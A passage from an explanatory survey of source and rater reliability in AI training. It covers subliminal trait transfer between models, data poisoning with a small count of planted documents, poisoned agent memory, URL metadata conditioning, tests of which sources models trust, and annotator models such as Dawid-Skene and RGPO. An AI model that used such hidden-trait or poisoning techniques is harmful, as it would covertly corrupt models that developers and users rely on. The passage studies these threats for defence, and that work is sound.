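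Provenance is therefore useful here, because a developer who knows that a dataset came from a close relative of the model in training has a reason for caution that they couldn't get from reading the text. But data from a model with a different ancestor isn't necessarily safe, since some 2026 research reports that ordinary language can pass a trait between different types of model.

Models also seem to pass on traits through ordinary language, even when its meaning contradicts the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes students trained on a teacher's faithful paraphrases of other texts. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. The paper concludes that filtering out content related to the trait isn't enough, and suggests tracking provenance and testing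 the model that produced the data.

Preference data may have the same weakness. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) includes a variant in which the training data are comparisons selected from an existing preference dataset. Every comparison could then be genuine, and the hidden influence could come entirely from which ones somebody selected.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, think subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small addition to the model's weights instead of the weights themselves. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a medium-sized addition and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

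The result also depended on the wording around the question. One student named the wolf 50 per cent of the time when its standard opening instructions matched those used in training, but 13 per cent when the researchers left them out. The original model named the wolf 9 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that subliminal learning is less general than it first appeared. It isn't conclusive, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA is very common, so an effect confined to it would still matter to many developers.

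Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of influence estimate on three models in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* and found that they didn't reliably do so, even though such estimates don't depend on what an item means. On one Qwen model with a preference for dogs, the 30 per cent of number lists with the highest scores passed on the preference as strongly as the full set. The same method worked much less well for elephants. On an OLMo model, scoring whole lists was almost useless except for dogs.

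Scoring individual tokens worked better, probably because a few tokens scattered over many lists produce most of the effect, and averaging over a list hides them. But the developer still has to choose a behaviour before measuring an item's influence on it, and a developer who doesn't suspect a hidden love of elephants has no reason to test for one.

Knowing the source can make these item checks more accurate. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, studied a related effect that earlier defences had failed to detect or remove reliably, even when the defender knew what to look for. Their method guesses the subject of the hidden bias by comparing a dataset's text with clean text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't.

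*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer of hidden traits without making the student worse at its task. If the method also works on other models and on traits the researchers didn't plant, it would weaken the case for relying on provenance here.

### What happens when good material comes from a distrusted source?

Discarding everything from a source that might be unsafe also throws out its good material, which sometimes no other source has. A forum for people with a rare disease may be full of bad advice and still contain the only description of a drug's side effect.

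Karunanidhi measured this cost in the same tests of agent memory. The system ranks notes by a score whose main part is:

score = a × similarity to the question + b × trust in the channel

Trust was 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for channels such as web pages. At the system's original settings (a = 0.60, b = 0.15), a trusted note got a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7, or 0.105. An untrusted note could outscore it if its similarity was higher by more than 0.105/0.60, or 0.175. The false notes were 0.32 higher in similarity, so they still outscored the trusted ones, and accuracy was 32 per cent, hardly better than the 30 per cent without any weighting.

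He then raised b to 0.35 and lowered a to 0.45. An untrusted note now needed a lead of 0.54, which the false ones didn't have, and accuracy recovered to 47.5 per cent.

But the weighting can fail when the correct answer comes from an untrusted channel. In another test he added no false notes and marked the true evidence as untrusted. Without the weighting, the agent answered 86 per cent of the questions correctly. With it, the figure was 4 per cent, and the system retrieved none of the evidence for any of the 120 questions. The agent usually replied that it didn't know, which is better than giving a false answer, but it had lost nearly all the benefit of its memory.

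The paper has one author, who is writing about his own company's product and is frank about its failures. The paper doesn't show how much a language model would lose if a developer trained it with similar weights. An agent looks up only a handful of notes for each question, so a small penalty can exclude a note completely, while a document with a low weight in training still has some effect. The penalty is more like a cut-off that removes a source from the training data altogether.

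A developer who keeps only training data from sites with a good grade also discards every site graded F, which is most of the web. The losses would probably fall most heavily on subjects and languages with few rated sources. They also depend on how much of each page the developer removes. Removing every page that has comments would discard 3.4 per cent of the pages in the sample that Graf and colleagues examined, while removing only the comments would keep the articles.

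Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of notes that can come from untrusted channels instead of lowering their scores, but he hasn't built this. A developer could similarly limit how much of a training collection comes from unrated sites, which would keep some of their good material.

The limit wouldn't do much against poisoning, however, because the attack in the gibberish experiment depended on the number of planted documents, not their share of the training data. The largest model in that experiment trained on about 260 billion tokens, so a limit of 0.1 per cent would still admit 260 million tokens from unrated sites, about 600 times as many as the 250 planted documents contained. The developer would still have to check the items or find a way to train the model on them more cautiously.

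## Does a model learn to trust better sources if told where text came from?

Labelling doubtful text with its source might make a model more cautious about it, provided the model learns which labels to trust. This could mean that it knows which sources are reliable, that it uses the better ones when it answers a question, or that it absorbed less from the bad ones during training. A person can know that a tabloid is unreliable and still repeat its gossip, and experiments show a similar gap in language models. ("Trust" here only means that a source's name makes the model more likely to repeat its claims.)

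### Training with web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a form of metadata conditioning that they call MeCo. It works like this:

1. Take the domain from each document's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, and put it above the document.
2. For the first 90 per cent of training, let the model read the label and predict the document. Only errors on the document count, so the model doesn't spend effort learning to predict labels.
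3. For the last 10 per cent, train on ordinary documents without labels. This phase is called the cooldown.

A label giving the text's source helps the model predict what comes next, because a financial report and a page of jokes continue differently after the words "Tim Cook".

The cooldown matters because people don't normally put a web address in front of their questions. A model that saw labels throughout training averaged 50.3 per cent on ten standard tests when it was given no labels. A model that never saw labels averaged 55.7 per cent, and the MeCo model averaged 56.7 per cent.

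These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. Without labels, a model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7 per cent, so MeCo needed a third less data. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but labels also helped at three other model sizes and with two other web collections, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. The gain was only one point on average. About half of it came from a single test, OpenBookQA, and scores fell on three of the ten tests.

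The experiments by Gao and colleagues don't settle whether the model learned to trust better sources. When they replaced each domain with a random string, so that all pages from one site shared a meaningless label, the average score was again 56.7 per cent. The model evidently benefits from knowing which documents belong together, even without recognisable site names. It could still learn that one random string tends to come with better information than another. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful groups of documents, or may just organise the text better without learning anything about quality.

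One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. MeCo raised the score from 35.2 to 38.5 per cent, but training on more unlabelled data raised it to 37.8. The gain is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from the labels to distrust bad sources.

A label can also steer the model's answers after training. MeCo answered 60.9 per cent of common-sense questions correctly when the researchers put the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, in front of them. It answered 53.6 per cent correctly with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7 per cent with no address. This shows that the model associates addresses with different kinds of text. But trivia sites are full of short questions with correct answers, so the Fact Monster address may have helped by suggesting a quiz rather than a reliable source.

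### What happens when the label is missing?

Even if a model learned exactly what every source writes, it wouldn't automatically favour the reliable ones. Without a label, an ideal predictor of text would combine the sources as follows:

P(answer | question) = the sum, over all sources, of P(source | question) × P(answer | question, source)

Here P(source | question) is the probability that a text containing this question came from that source. Suppose that three-quarters of the text about a herbal remedy comes from shops that claim it cures colds, and the rest from medical references that deny it. Without a label, the ideal predictor would give the shops' claim a 75 per cent chance. With a medical reference's address in front of the question, it would predict the denial instead. A model that can separate the sources therefore still needs something to indicate which one to use.

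Real models aren't ideal predictors, but the formula suggests why longer prompts might help. A longer prompt contains more clues about the kind of source it resembles, even without a label.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with labels on 90 per cent of the documents. A model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match an unlabelled model trained on 100 billion, but only when each test question came after five worked examples. Without the examples, the labelled model's final score was 46.9 per cent and the unlabelled model's was 46.7.

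They also tried MeCo and couldn't reproduce its gains. Their version scored the same as the unlabelled model when given five examples and slightly worse when given none. They suggest that differences in data, models or testing software could be responsible. Both groups found that addresses can help, but the benefit depends on details that nobody fully understands.

### Should developers label text with a source or a grade?

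Fan and colleagues also compared addresses with other labels. One was a quality score from 0 to 5 for how educational a page is. Another combined one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, making 576 possible labels. The table shows average test scores from both studies. The columns use different tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Label in front of the text | Gao and colleagues (per cent) | Fan and colleagues, with five examples (per cent) |
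|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 56.8 | 47.8 |
| Random string for each domain | 56.7 | not tested |
| Topic | 56.6 | 46.7 (with format) |
| Quality score | not tested | 46.6 |
| Full web address and quality score | not tested | 46.1 |

The studies that seem to disagree about topics used different labels. Gao and colleagues had a language model write a short description of each document, such as "technology leader biography", which is much more specific than one of 576 categories. Writing the descriptions took about as much computing as the training itself.

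Reliability grades might still help a model, even though quality scores failed. The scores measured educational value, and a classifier had computed them from each page's text. The model reads the same text, so the scores added little information that it couldn't soon work out for itself. The pages also came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection that had already been filtered for high scores, so there wasn't much variation left to learn from. A grade based on a website's track record would add information that isn't on the page, but neither study tested one.

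There are good arguments for both sorts of label. An address lets the model learn that a site is better on some subjects than on others, which a single grade hides. It also doesn't pass on a grader's mistakes.

A model can't learn much about a site from three pages, and much of the web consists of small sites. A reliability grade lets the model apply what it has learned from thousands of similar sites. The grade can also include evidence that the training text lacks, such as the results of a fact-check.

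In this study, combining the web address with a quality score did slightly worse than using no label. Fan and colleagues think the two labels may have given conflicting signals. Neither label would solve the problem of strangers' comments on a newspaper's page.

### Can a model infer reliability from its training data?

A few small experiments have tested whether a model can work out which source to rely on when no one has graded the sources. *Taken out of context* fine-tuned GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the data also included an unsourced description that agreed with one of the outlets. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

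When TechNews had agreed with all the unattributed descriptions, the model repeated TechNews's version 98 per cent of the time. The rate was 100 per cent when TechNews had agreed with 90 per cent of them, and 92 per cent when it had agreed with 75 per cent. The model therefore mostly chose the better source rather than copying each source in proportion to its record. When the outlets were equally reliable, the model still chose TechNews 60 per cent of the time, although nothing in the data justified this slight preference.

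The result is striking for such a small dataset, but the model only had to repeat a description. Early tests of whether it would act on the reliable outlet's description were inconclusive. If the unattributed text had been false, the same process would have taught the model to favour the outlet that made the same mistakes.

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* comes closer to showing that a model can learn less from a bad source. The tags on its statements were random strings, so the model couldn't have known beforehand which ones were reliable, yet the tags affected its later learning. The setting was artificial, though. Real websites are rarely as consistent as these tags, and a bad one may be right about most things.

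Gao and colleagues describe a related 2024 study in which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on invented biographies mixed with unrelated text, which served as junk. The models memorised more of the biographies when a special token came before them. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped the models recognise a high-quality source, and that web addresses might do the same.

However, junk here means text that isn't worth memorising, which needn't be false. Learning to ignore it teaches a model which sources are worth memorising rather than which are accurate. A well-organised site full of invented facts might look as worthwhile as an accurate one.

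Earlier work had tested source labels on artificial biographies, and MeCo, by Gao and colleagues, tested them on real web pages. In a later synthetic experiment, Higuchi and colleagues found, according to Fan and colleagues, that labels could make a model worse at handling short prompts. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tested whether their models had learned fewer false claims from unreliable sites. The evidence that models can learn less from bad sources therefore comes from small experiments with artificial data, not from realistic pretraining.

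### What do models know about real sources?

Current models have some information about the reputations of real outlets, even though developers usually train them without source labels. They may have learned this from what other people write about those outlets.

*Brand-as-Memory* tested models that can read images. The researchers made screenshots of six dull, non-political articles and swapped the newspaper's name at the top. They asked each model whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source and measured its log-odds of answering yes, which is the logarithm of P(yes)/P(no). In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model they studied, the log-odds ranged from +6.32 for The New York Times (a 99.8 per cent probability of yes) to −4.59 for the National Enquirer (about 1 per cent).

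The model's ranking of eight outlets was close to Media Bias/Fact Check's, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but with so few outlets the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.26 to 1.00. The model also ranked the Daily Mail too high. A logo alone, without the name in readable text, had a similar but smaller effect.

The researchers then gave the articles signs of poor sourcing. The model still tended to answer yes if a respected outlet's name was at the top, and the outlet mattered about 1.8 times as much as the content. Adjusting the model's internal activity reduced this effect by 41 per cent. The researchers treat the effect as a failure to look at the evidence, but they asked the model about the *source*, and one bad article shouldn't change a source's grade much. It would have been better to ask whether the article's claims were true.

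Models do less well when tested on a larger set of sources. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) describes Learn2Discern, a benchmark that attributes altered answers to real news sites with independent reliability ratings. The benchmark distinguishes models that misjudge a site from models that judge it correctly but don't use that judgment. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), whose method matches that description, found that models' own ratings correlated at 0.41 with the independent ratings. This is fairly close to the correlation of 0.50 that Yang and Menczer found between models and experts.

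### Do models use what they know?

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* also measured how much the models changed their answers in response to each site's claims. The correlation between this change and the site's independently rated reliability was only 0.089. If the models had followed their own ratings perfectly, that correlation would have been about 0.41, so poor ratings explain only part of the shortfall. The changes correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings, so the models did use those ratings to some extent. Bigger and newer models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling good sources from bad.

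Ahdritz and Kleiman found a similar gap with the SMeL Test. They gave models documents about invented subjects, written in the style of sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica and a fan-fiction site, and labelled with matching addresses. They told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents. In the first task, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the model was supposed to say it didn't know. In the second, a reliable document contradicted an unreliable one. In the third, the model had to write a summary that left out a fact found only in the unreliable document.

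The table shows how often four models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction. In the second and third tasks, the reliable document was from Britannica.

| Model | Fan fiction alone (per cent) | Contradiction (per cent) | Summary (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 29.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 33.5 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 48.7 |

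o3 almost always chose Britannica over fan fiction when they disagreed, so it could clearly tell them apart. But when fan fiction was all it had, it repeated the story's facts almost every time. It behaved as if its task were to find the best available source, even when the best available source was worthless. In another test, Gemini noted that a Reuters article was more trustworthy than its rival and then still answered "I don't know". These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

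Repetition can also outweigh a model's preference for one source over another. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or thing. They had 7,440 such pairs and showed each one in both orders. The sources were invented too, and the measure was simple:

source preference = P(answer with the sources named) − P(same answer with no sources named)

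Subtracting the second probability removes any preference the model already had for one of the answers. All the models preferred information with a source to information without one. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual.

The invented sources had no track record, so this ranking is closer to a stereotype than to a measure of reliability. It may be a sensible starting point, but a real government agency can lie and an unknown individual can be an expert.

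Schuster and colleagues then set a government agency against social media users in three ways:

- When one user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the user's answer. The average preference moved by 30 percentage points.
- When two different users each posted the same table, all the models switched again, and the average moved by 34 points.
- When a single table named both users, the models stayed with the government, and the average moved by only 6 points.

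The models gave almost no more weight to a claim from two sources than to a claim repeated by one source, although a second source should count for more. They responded instead to how often the text appeared. Copied websites can mislead truth-discovery methods in a similar way, but here the copying was plainly visible. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough.

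Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained a small Gemma model to answer the same way when a table appeared twice as it had when the table appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent and kept at least 72.5 per cent of the model's original preferences, whether or not those preferences were justified. Nobody knows whether the method would work on ordinary web pages.

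Models can also mistake a technical style for good evidence. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the percentage of customers a company keeps. They measured one source's influence with the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (this source's estimate − average of the other sources)

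If the others average 82 per cent, an analyst claims 49 and the model answers 60, the index is (60 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.67. An index of 0 means the model followed the others, and 1 means it followed the analyst.

When the analyst only stated a number, it had little influence on the models. A plausible description of the analyst's method gave the number much more influence, and valid statistics added more. But impossible statistics, such as a margin of error dozens of times too small for the number of customers surveyed, added about 74 per cent as much as valid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average index of 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones.

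All six models spotted that mistake at least 95 per cent of the time when they saw the claim on its own. They were much worse at spotting some of the other mistakes, so they weren't always failing to use an ability they had. In the group conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible margin in 29 per cent of its written reasoning, and still endorsed the analyst in about half of those cases.

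When the researchers told the models exactly which statistical checks to make, GPT-5.4's index fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics and by only 0.04 for valid ones. Opus's fell by 0.39 and 0.18. The researchers concluded that the checklist only made the models more sceptical of everything. That seems too pessimistic about these two, which can be somewhat selective when given a checklist, though a developer couldn't normally provide one so precise.

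The models did better when the researcher gave them a source's record directly. In Guan's experiment, two people in an invented village had each made 20 forecasts of the river's level. One had been right 18 times and the other 10. Six models saw the full record and rated how likely various claims were, from 0 to 100.

If every level of accuracy seems equally likely beforehand, a forecaster who has been right 18 times out of 20 has an 86 per cent chance (19/22) of being right next time, and one who has been right 10 times out of 20 has a 50 per cent chance. For a forecast that would otherwise have a 50 per cent chance of being right, the better forecaster's endorsement should therefore add roughly 36 percentage points more than the other's. Across the six models, the difference ranged from 15.5 to 41.1 points, and for four of them it was within seven points of 36.

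It is less clear that the models limited their trust to subjects where it was warranted. Five models also gave the better forecaster 18 to 30 points more on claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether conditions in the goat pens had caused a fever, though skill at forecasting a river is weak evidence of knowledge about fevers. The sixth model, Llama, gave the better forecaster only 3 points more on such claims.

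The record made almost no difference to claims about spirits, which the models rated very unlikely from the start. To check whether that low starting estimate was the reason, Guan had the models answer as residents of a village where people believe in spirits. The gap between natural and spiritual claims remained in four of the five models. In the original setting, all six gave the better forecaster less credit on natural causes if he said that a river spirit had told him the answers, even though his record was the same. So the models' answers depended on how a source claimed to know something, as well as how often the source had been right.

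The test used only eight pairs of claims set in an invented village, and the models saw the whole record each time. Even so, a developer who knows a source's track record on a subject may do better by putting it in the prompt than by relying on the model to remember the source's reputation.

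## How is a rater's reliability estimated, and does using it help?

The most direct way to measure a rater's reliability is with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers. *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) describes this as a common way to catch raters who answer at random. But each gold question costs money without producing new data, so developers want to use as few as possible.

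### How much do gold questions reveal?

A handful of gold questions gives a very imprecise estimate of a rater's accuracy. If a rater gets 8 out of 10 right, the 95 per cent confidence interval for true accuracy runs from about 49 to 94 per cent. If the rater gets 80 out of 100 right, it runs from about 72 to 88 per cent. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives 74 to 86 per cent for the second case, which is a little too narrow. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many questions.

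Suppose a developer tests raters on ten questions with two options each and passes those who get at least eight right. About 5 per cent of raters who guess every answer will pass, and about a third of raters who are right 80 per cent of the time will fail.

The mix of questions matters as well. If 95 of 100 gold questions have the answer "safe", a rater who always clicks "safe" scores 95 per cent without reading anything. Raykar and Yu avoid this by looking at each kind of question separately:

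score = (share of dangerous items labelled correctly + share of safe items labelled correctly − 1)²

A rater who always clicks "safe" gets (0 + 1 − 1)², or 0. A rater who is right 80 per cent of the time on both safe and unsafe items gets 0.36, and a perfect rater gets 1. A rater who is always wrong also gets 1, because a developer who notices can reverse every answer.

### Why isn't agreement the same as accuracy?

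If there are no known answers, developers often measure how well raters agree with each other. Raters who guess will sometimes agree by luck, so the usual statistics correct for this:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On a chance-corrected measure of agreement between raters, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two best-known measures differ in how they calculate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa uses how often each rater gives each label, while Krippendorff's alpha pools all the raters' labels first.

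Suppose two raters each label the same 100 answers. They both call 55 answers safe and both call 15 dangerous, so they agree on 70 per cent. Overall, one rater calls 80 answers safe and the other calls 60 safe. The two statistics are then:

- kappa: chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.32.
- alpha: 70 per cent of the pooled labels are "safe", so chance agreement is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and alpha is (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.29. (This leaves out a small correction for sample size, which doesn't change the rounded figure.)

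Agreement of 70 per cent is therefore less impressive than it sounds. We also can't tell from either statistic which rater is better, or whether either is right. Two raters who always pick the wrong one of two labels agree perfectly. Passonneau and Carpenter also mention a project to mark names in text, in which raters tended to miss the same difficult names, so their agreement made them look more accurate than they were.

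Low adjusted agreement doesn't prove that raters are bad, either. Suppose two raters each label 90 per cent of items correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree 82 per cent of the time. If half the items are safe, their kappa is 0.64, but if 95 per cent are safe, it drops to 0.25, although the raters are just as accurate as before. (Passonneau and Carpenter make the same point with an example that comes out slightly below zero, but they treat 90 per cent accuracy as if it were 90 per cent agreement.)

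### Estimating the raters and the answers together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a better method that estimates the true answers and the sources' accuracy together, as truth discovery does for websites. They were working on medical records, where several doctors may question the same patient and nobody knows the true answer.

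The model assumes that every item has one true label, which is debatable for many preferences. Each rater has a confusion matrix, whose entry C(t, k) is the probability that the rater gives label k when the true label is t. The share of items whose true label is t is π(t). The model also assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, so we can multiply their probabilities together. Bayes' rule then gives:

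P(true label is t) = π(t) × the product of C(t, label given) over all the item's raters, divided by the sum of the same expression over every possible true label

At the start, nobody knows π or the confusion matrices. The method therefore works in rounds:

1. Start from the votes. If two of three raters chose A, give the item a two-thirds probability of being A.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate each rater's confusion matrix. C(t, k) is the total probability of t over the items that the rater labelled k, divided by the total probability of t over all the items that the rater labelled. Set π(t) to the average probability of t over all items.
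3. Use the formula above to recalculate every item's probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures barely change.

For example, suppose three items have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 of being A, and a rater labelled them A, A and B. The estimate of C(A, A) for this rater is (0.9 + 0.6)/(0.9 + 0.6 + 0.2), or 0.88.

Each round makes the observed labels at least as probable under the model as before. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", though it can settle on an answer that is better than similar answers but not the best overall.

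The method can overrule a majority. Suppose A and B are equally likely beforehand, and three raters with these confusion matrices label an item:

| Rater | P(says A) if A is true | P(says B) if A is true | P(says A) if B is true | P(says B) if B is true | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent accurate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | A |
| 60 per cent accurate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | B |
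| Always says B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B |

The majority says B, but the model gives A a probability of about 73 per cent. The figure for A is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16 and the figure for B is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.06, so the probability of A is 0.16/0.22. The third rater would have said B whatever the truth was, so that vote multiplies both figures by 1 and has no effect.

This amounts to a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is the logarithm of their odds of being right. The first rater's weight is 1.39, the second's is 0.41 and the third's is 0.

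Passonneau and Carpenter tested the model on 45 English words, with raters choosing which dictionary meaning a word had in each sentence. They collected labels from up to 25 crowdsourced raters per sentence, at less than half the cost of using trained raters in the conventional way. For most sentences, the model assigned a high probability to one meaning, even for words on which the trained raters had agreed poorly. Developers can use these probabilities to choose which labels to recheck first, although a meaning with a high probability can still be wrong.

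Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a rater is equally error-prone on every item with the same true label. GLAD, a later model by Whitehill and colleagues, also estimates how easy each item is:

P(rater is right) = σ(rater's ability × easiness of the item)

A rater with an ability of 2 is right 88 per cent of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 60 per cent when the easiness is 0.2. MACE, by Hovy and colleagues, instead models a rater as sometimes giving the true label and otherwise guessing, with each rater favouring some labels over others. It is simpler than a full confusion matrix and well suited to finding raters who don't read the questions.

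### Reliability in preference data

The weighted Bradley-Terry formula, σ(β × gap), has the same form as GLAD's. The rater's β, which researchers call rationality, corresponds to ability in GLAD, and the gap between the hidden scores corresponds to how easy the item is.

Giving every rater the same average β doesn't work. Suppose half the raters have a β of 2 and the other half click at random. Together they pick the better answer 69 per cent of the time when it leads by one point, and 75 per cent when it leads by three. A single β that fits the 69 per cent predicts 92 per cent for a three-point lead. Because of the random clicking, the model would underestimate how much the answers differ in quality.

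Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, show how to estimate β from choices. The formula can be turned round:

β × gap = log(P / (1 − P))

Here P is how often the rater picks the better answer. If one rater picks it 88 per cent of the time and another 62 per cent of the time on the same pair, the results are about 2 and 0.5, so the first rater's β is four times the second's. We can't tell whether the β values are 2 and 0.5 with a gap of 1, or 1 and 0.25 with a gap of 2, but only their ratio matters for weighting raters.

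Freedman and colleagues tested this on two simulated raters with β values of 0.01 and 1. They call the procedure accurate because the mean squared error was 0.061, but that corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25, which is large compared with a β of 0.01. Real raters would also be harder to measure, because someone shown the same pair repeatedly will probably remember their last answer.

*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) extends the idea by giving each rater a separate β for each type of question, much as Samet suggested separate reliability ratings for different subjects. A doctor may then have a high β on medical questions and a low one on poetry. But the paper mostly treats these values as known, and estimating them would take many more labels.

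*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring raters by how consistently they answer, for example when a question is repeated later or reworded, and weighting their feedback by that score when training the reward model.

### Which rater should a developer ask?

If raters differ, a developer can also choose whom to ask, and the most rational rater isn't always the best choice. As Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, a perfectly rational rater always picks the better answer, so their choices show which answer is better but not by how much. A rater who sometimes errs does so more often when the answers are close, so the frequency of their mistakes indicates the size of the gap.

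The information a single choice provides about the gap is β² × P × (1 − P). When the gap is three points, a rater with a β of 1 provides more than four times as much information as a rater with a β of 2, because the second rater's choice is almost certain in advance. When the gap is only 0.2, the second rater provides nearly four times as much as the first.

This matters for RLHF because the reward model has to learn how much better one answer is, not just which is better. But the advantage depends on knowing each rater's β, and Barnett and colleagues assume it is known. If a rater whose β is unknown picks one answer 60 per cent of the time, the answers may be close in quality or the rater may be careless.

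Freedman and colleagues tested active choice on a simulated system that recommends research papers. At each step, the system either recommended a conference or asked one of three professors which of two types of paper was more relevant. One professor answered at random (β = 0), one almost at random (β = 0.01) and one almost perfectly (β = 50). Their method planned several steps ahead, weighing how much an answer might reveal against the penalty for asking.

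Over 20 versions of the problem, the planning method earned the highest average reward and learned the papers' relevance most accurately. But the other methods, which asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped, were easy to beat because they learned relevance only from the professor with a β of 0.01. That professor would prefer a type of paper scoring 8 to one scoring 1 only about 52 per cent of the time.

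A fairer comparison used the same planning method but picked the professor at random. It usually failed to find the best conference, which is good evidence that choosing the rater helped. But this evidence comes from a problem with three types of paper, not from training a language model. Freedman and colleagues say extending the method to neural network reward models would be a significant engineering challenge.

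### A full test on language models

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used reliability estimates to train language models. Their method, released in July 2026, is called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, or RGPO. It works as follows:

1. Record each rater's judgment of a pair as a vote for answer A, a vote for answer B or a tie.
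2. Use Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a confusion matrix for every rater and the probability of each true label for every pair.
3. Keep the most probable label, and drop the pair if that label is a tie.
4. Score each rater by averaging the three entries of the confusion matrix in which the rater's label matches the true one.
5. Calculate how strongly the raters who chose a side agree, giving more weight to those with higher scores.
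6. Multiply the pair's term in the DPO objective by a weight that rises with this agreement.

The fifth step uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If p is the reliability-weighted share of votes for A, and ties don't count, then:

agreement = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when the votes split evenly. The sixth step rescales it:

training weight = ½ × (tanh(agreement / λ) + 1)

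The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, and λ controls how steeply the weight rises. Huang and colleagues normally set λ to 1. With five equally reliable raters, the results are:

| Vote | Agreement | Training weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4–1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 3–2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |

A 3–2 split has almost no agreement, yet it still gets 58 per cent as much weight as a unanimous vote. The formula never gives a weight below one half, so it cannot nearly eliminate a contested pair. (An appendix describes the output as normalised to a range from 0 to 1, but the formula itself only runs from 0.5 to 0.88.)

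RGPO grades the rater and the comparison separately, as the Admiralty Code would, but it bases both grades on the same votes. Under the code, the item's grade should rest on separate evidence. In RGPO, a comparison can therefore get a high agreement score because several raters with good scores made the same mistake.

The rater score also gives too much credit to raters who don't read. With three possible labels, someone who always votes B gets an average score of 1/3, about half that of a typical rater in the study. Step 2 correctly ignores such a rater when it chooses the label, but step 5 still counts their vote.

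### Did RGPO help?

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two public datasets. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons labelled by 227 raters, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA, using DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. The ordinary versions of these methods gave every rater an equal vote and every remaining pair an equal weight.

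They then compared the models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models on two sets of questions, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The table shows the percentage of comparisons won without and with RGPO. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

| Data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
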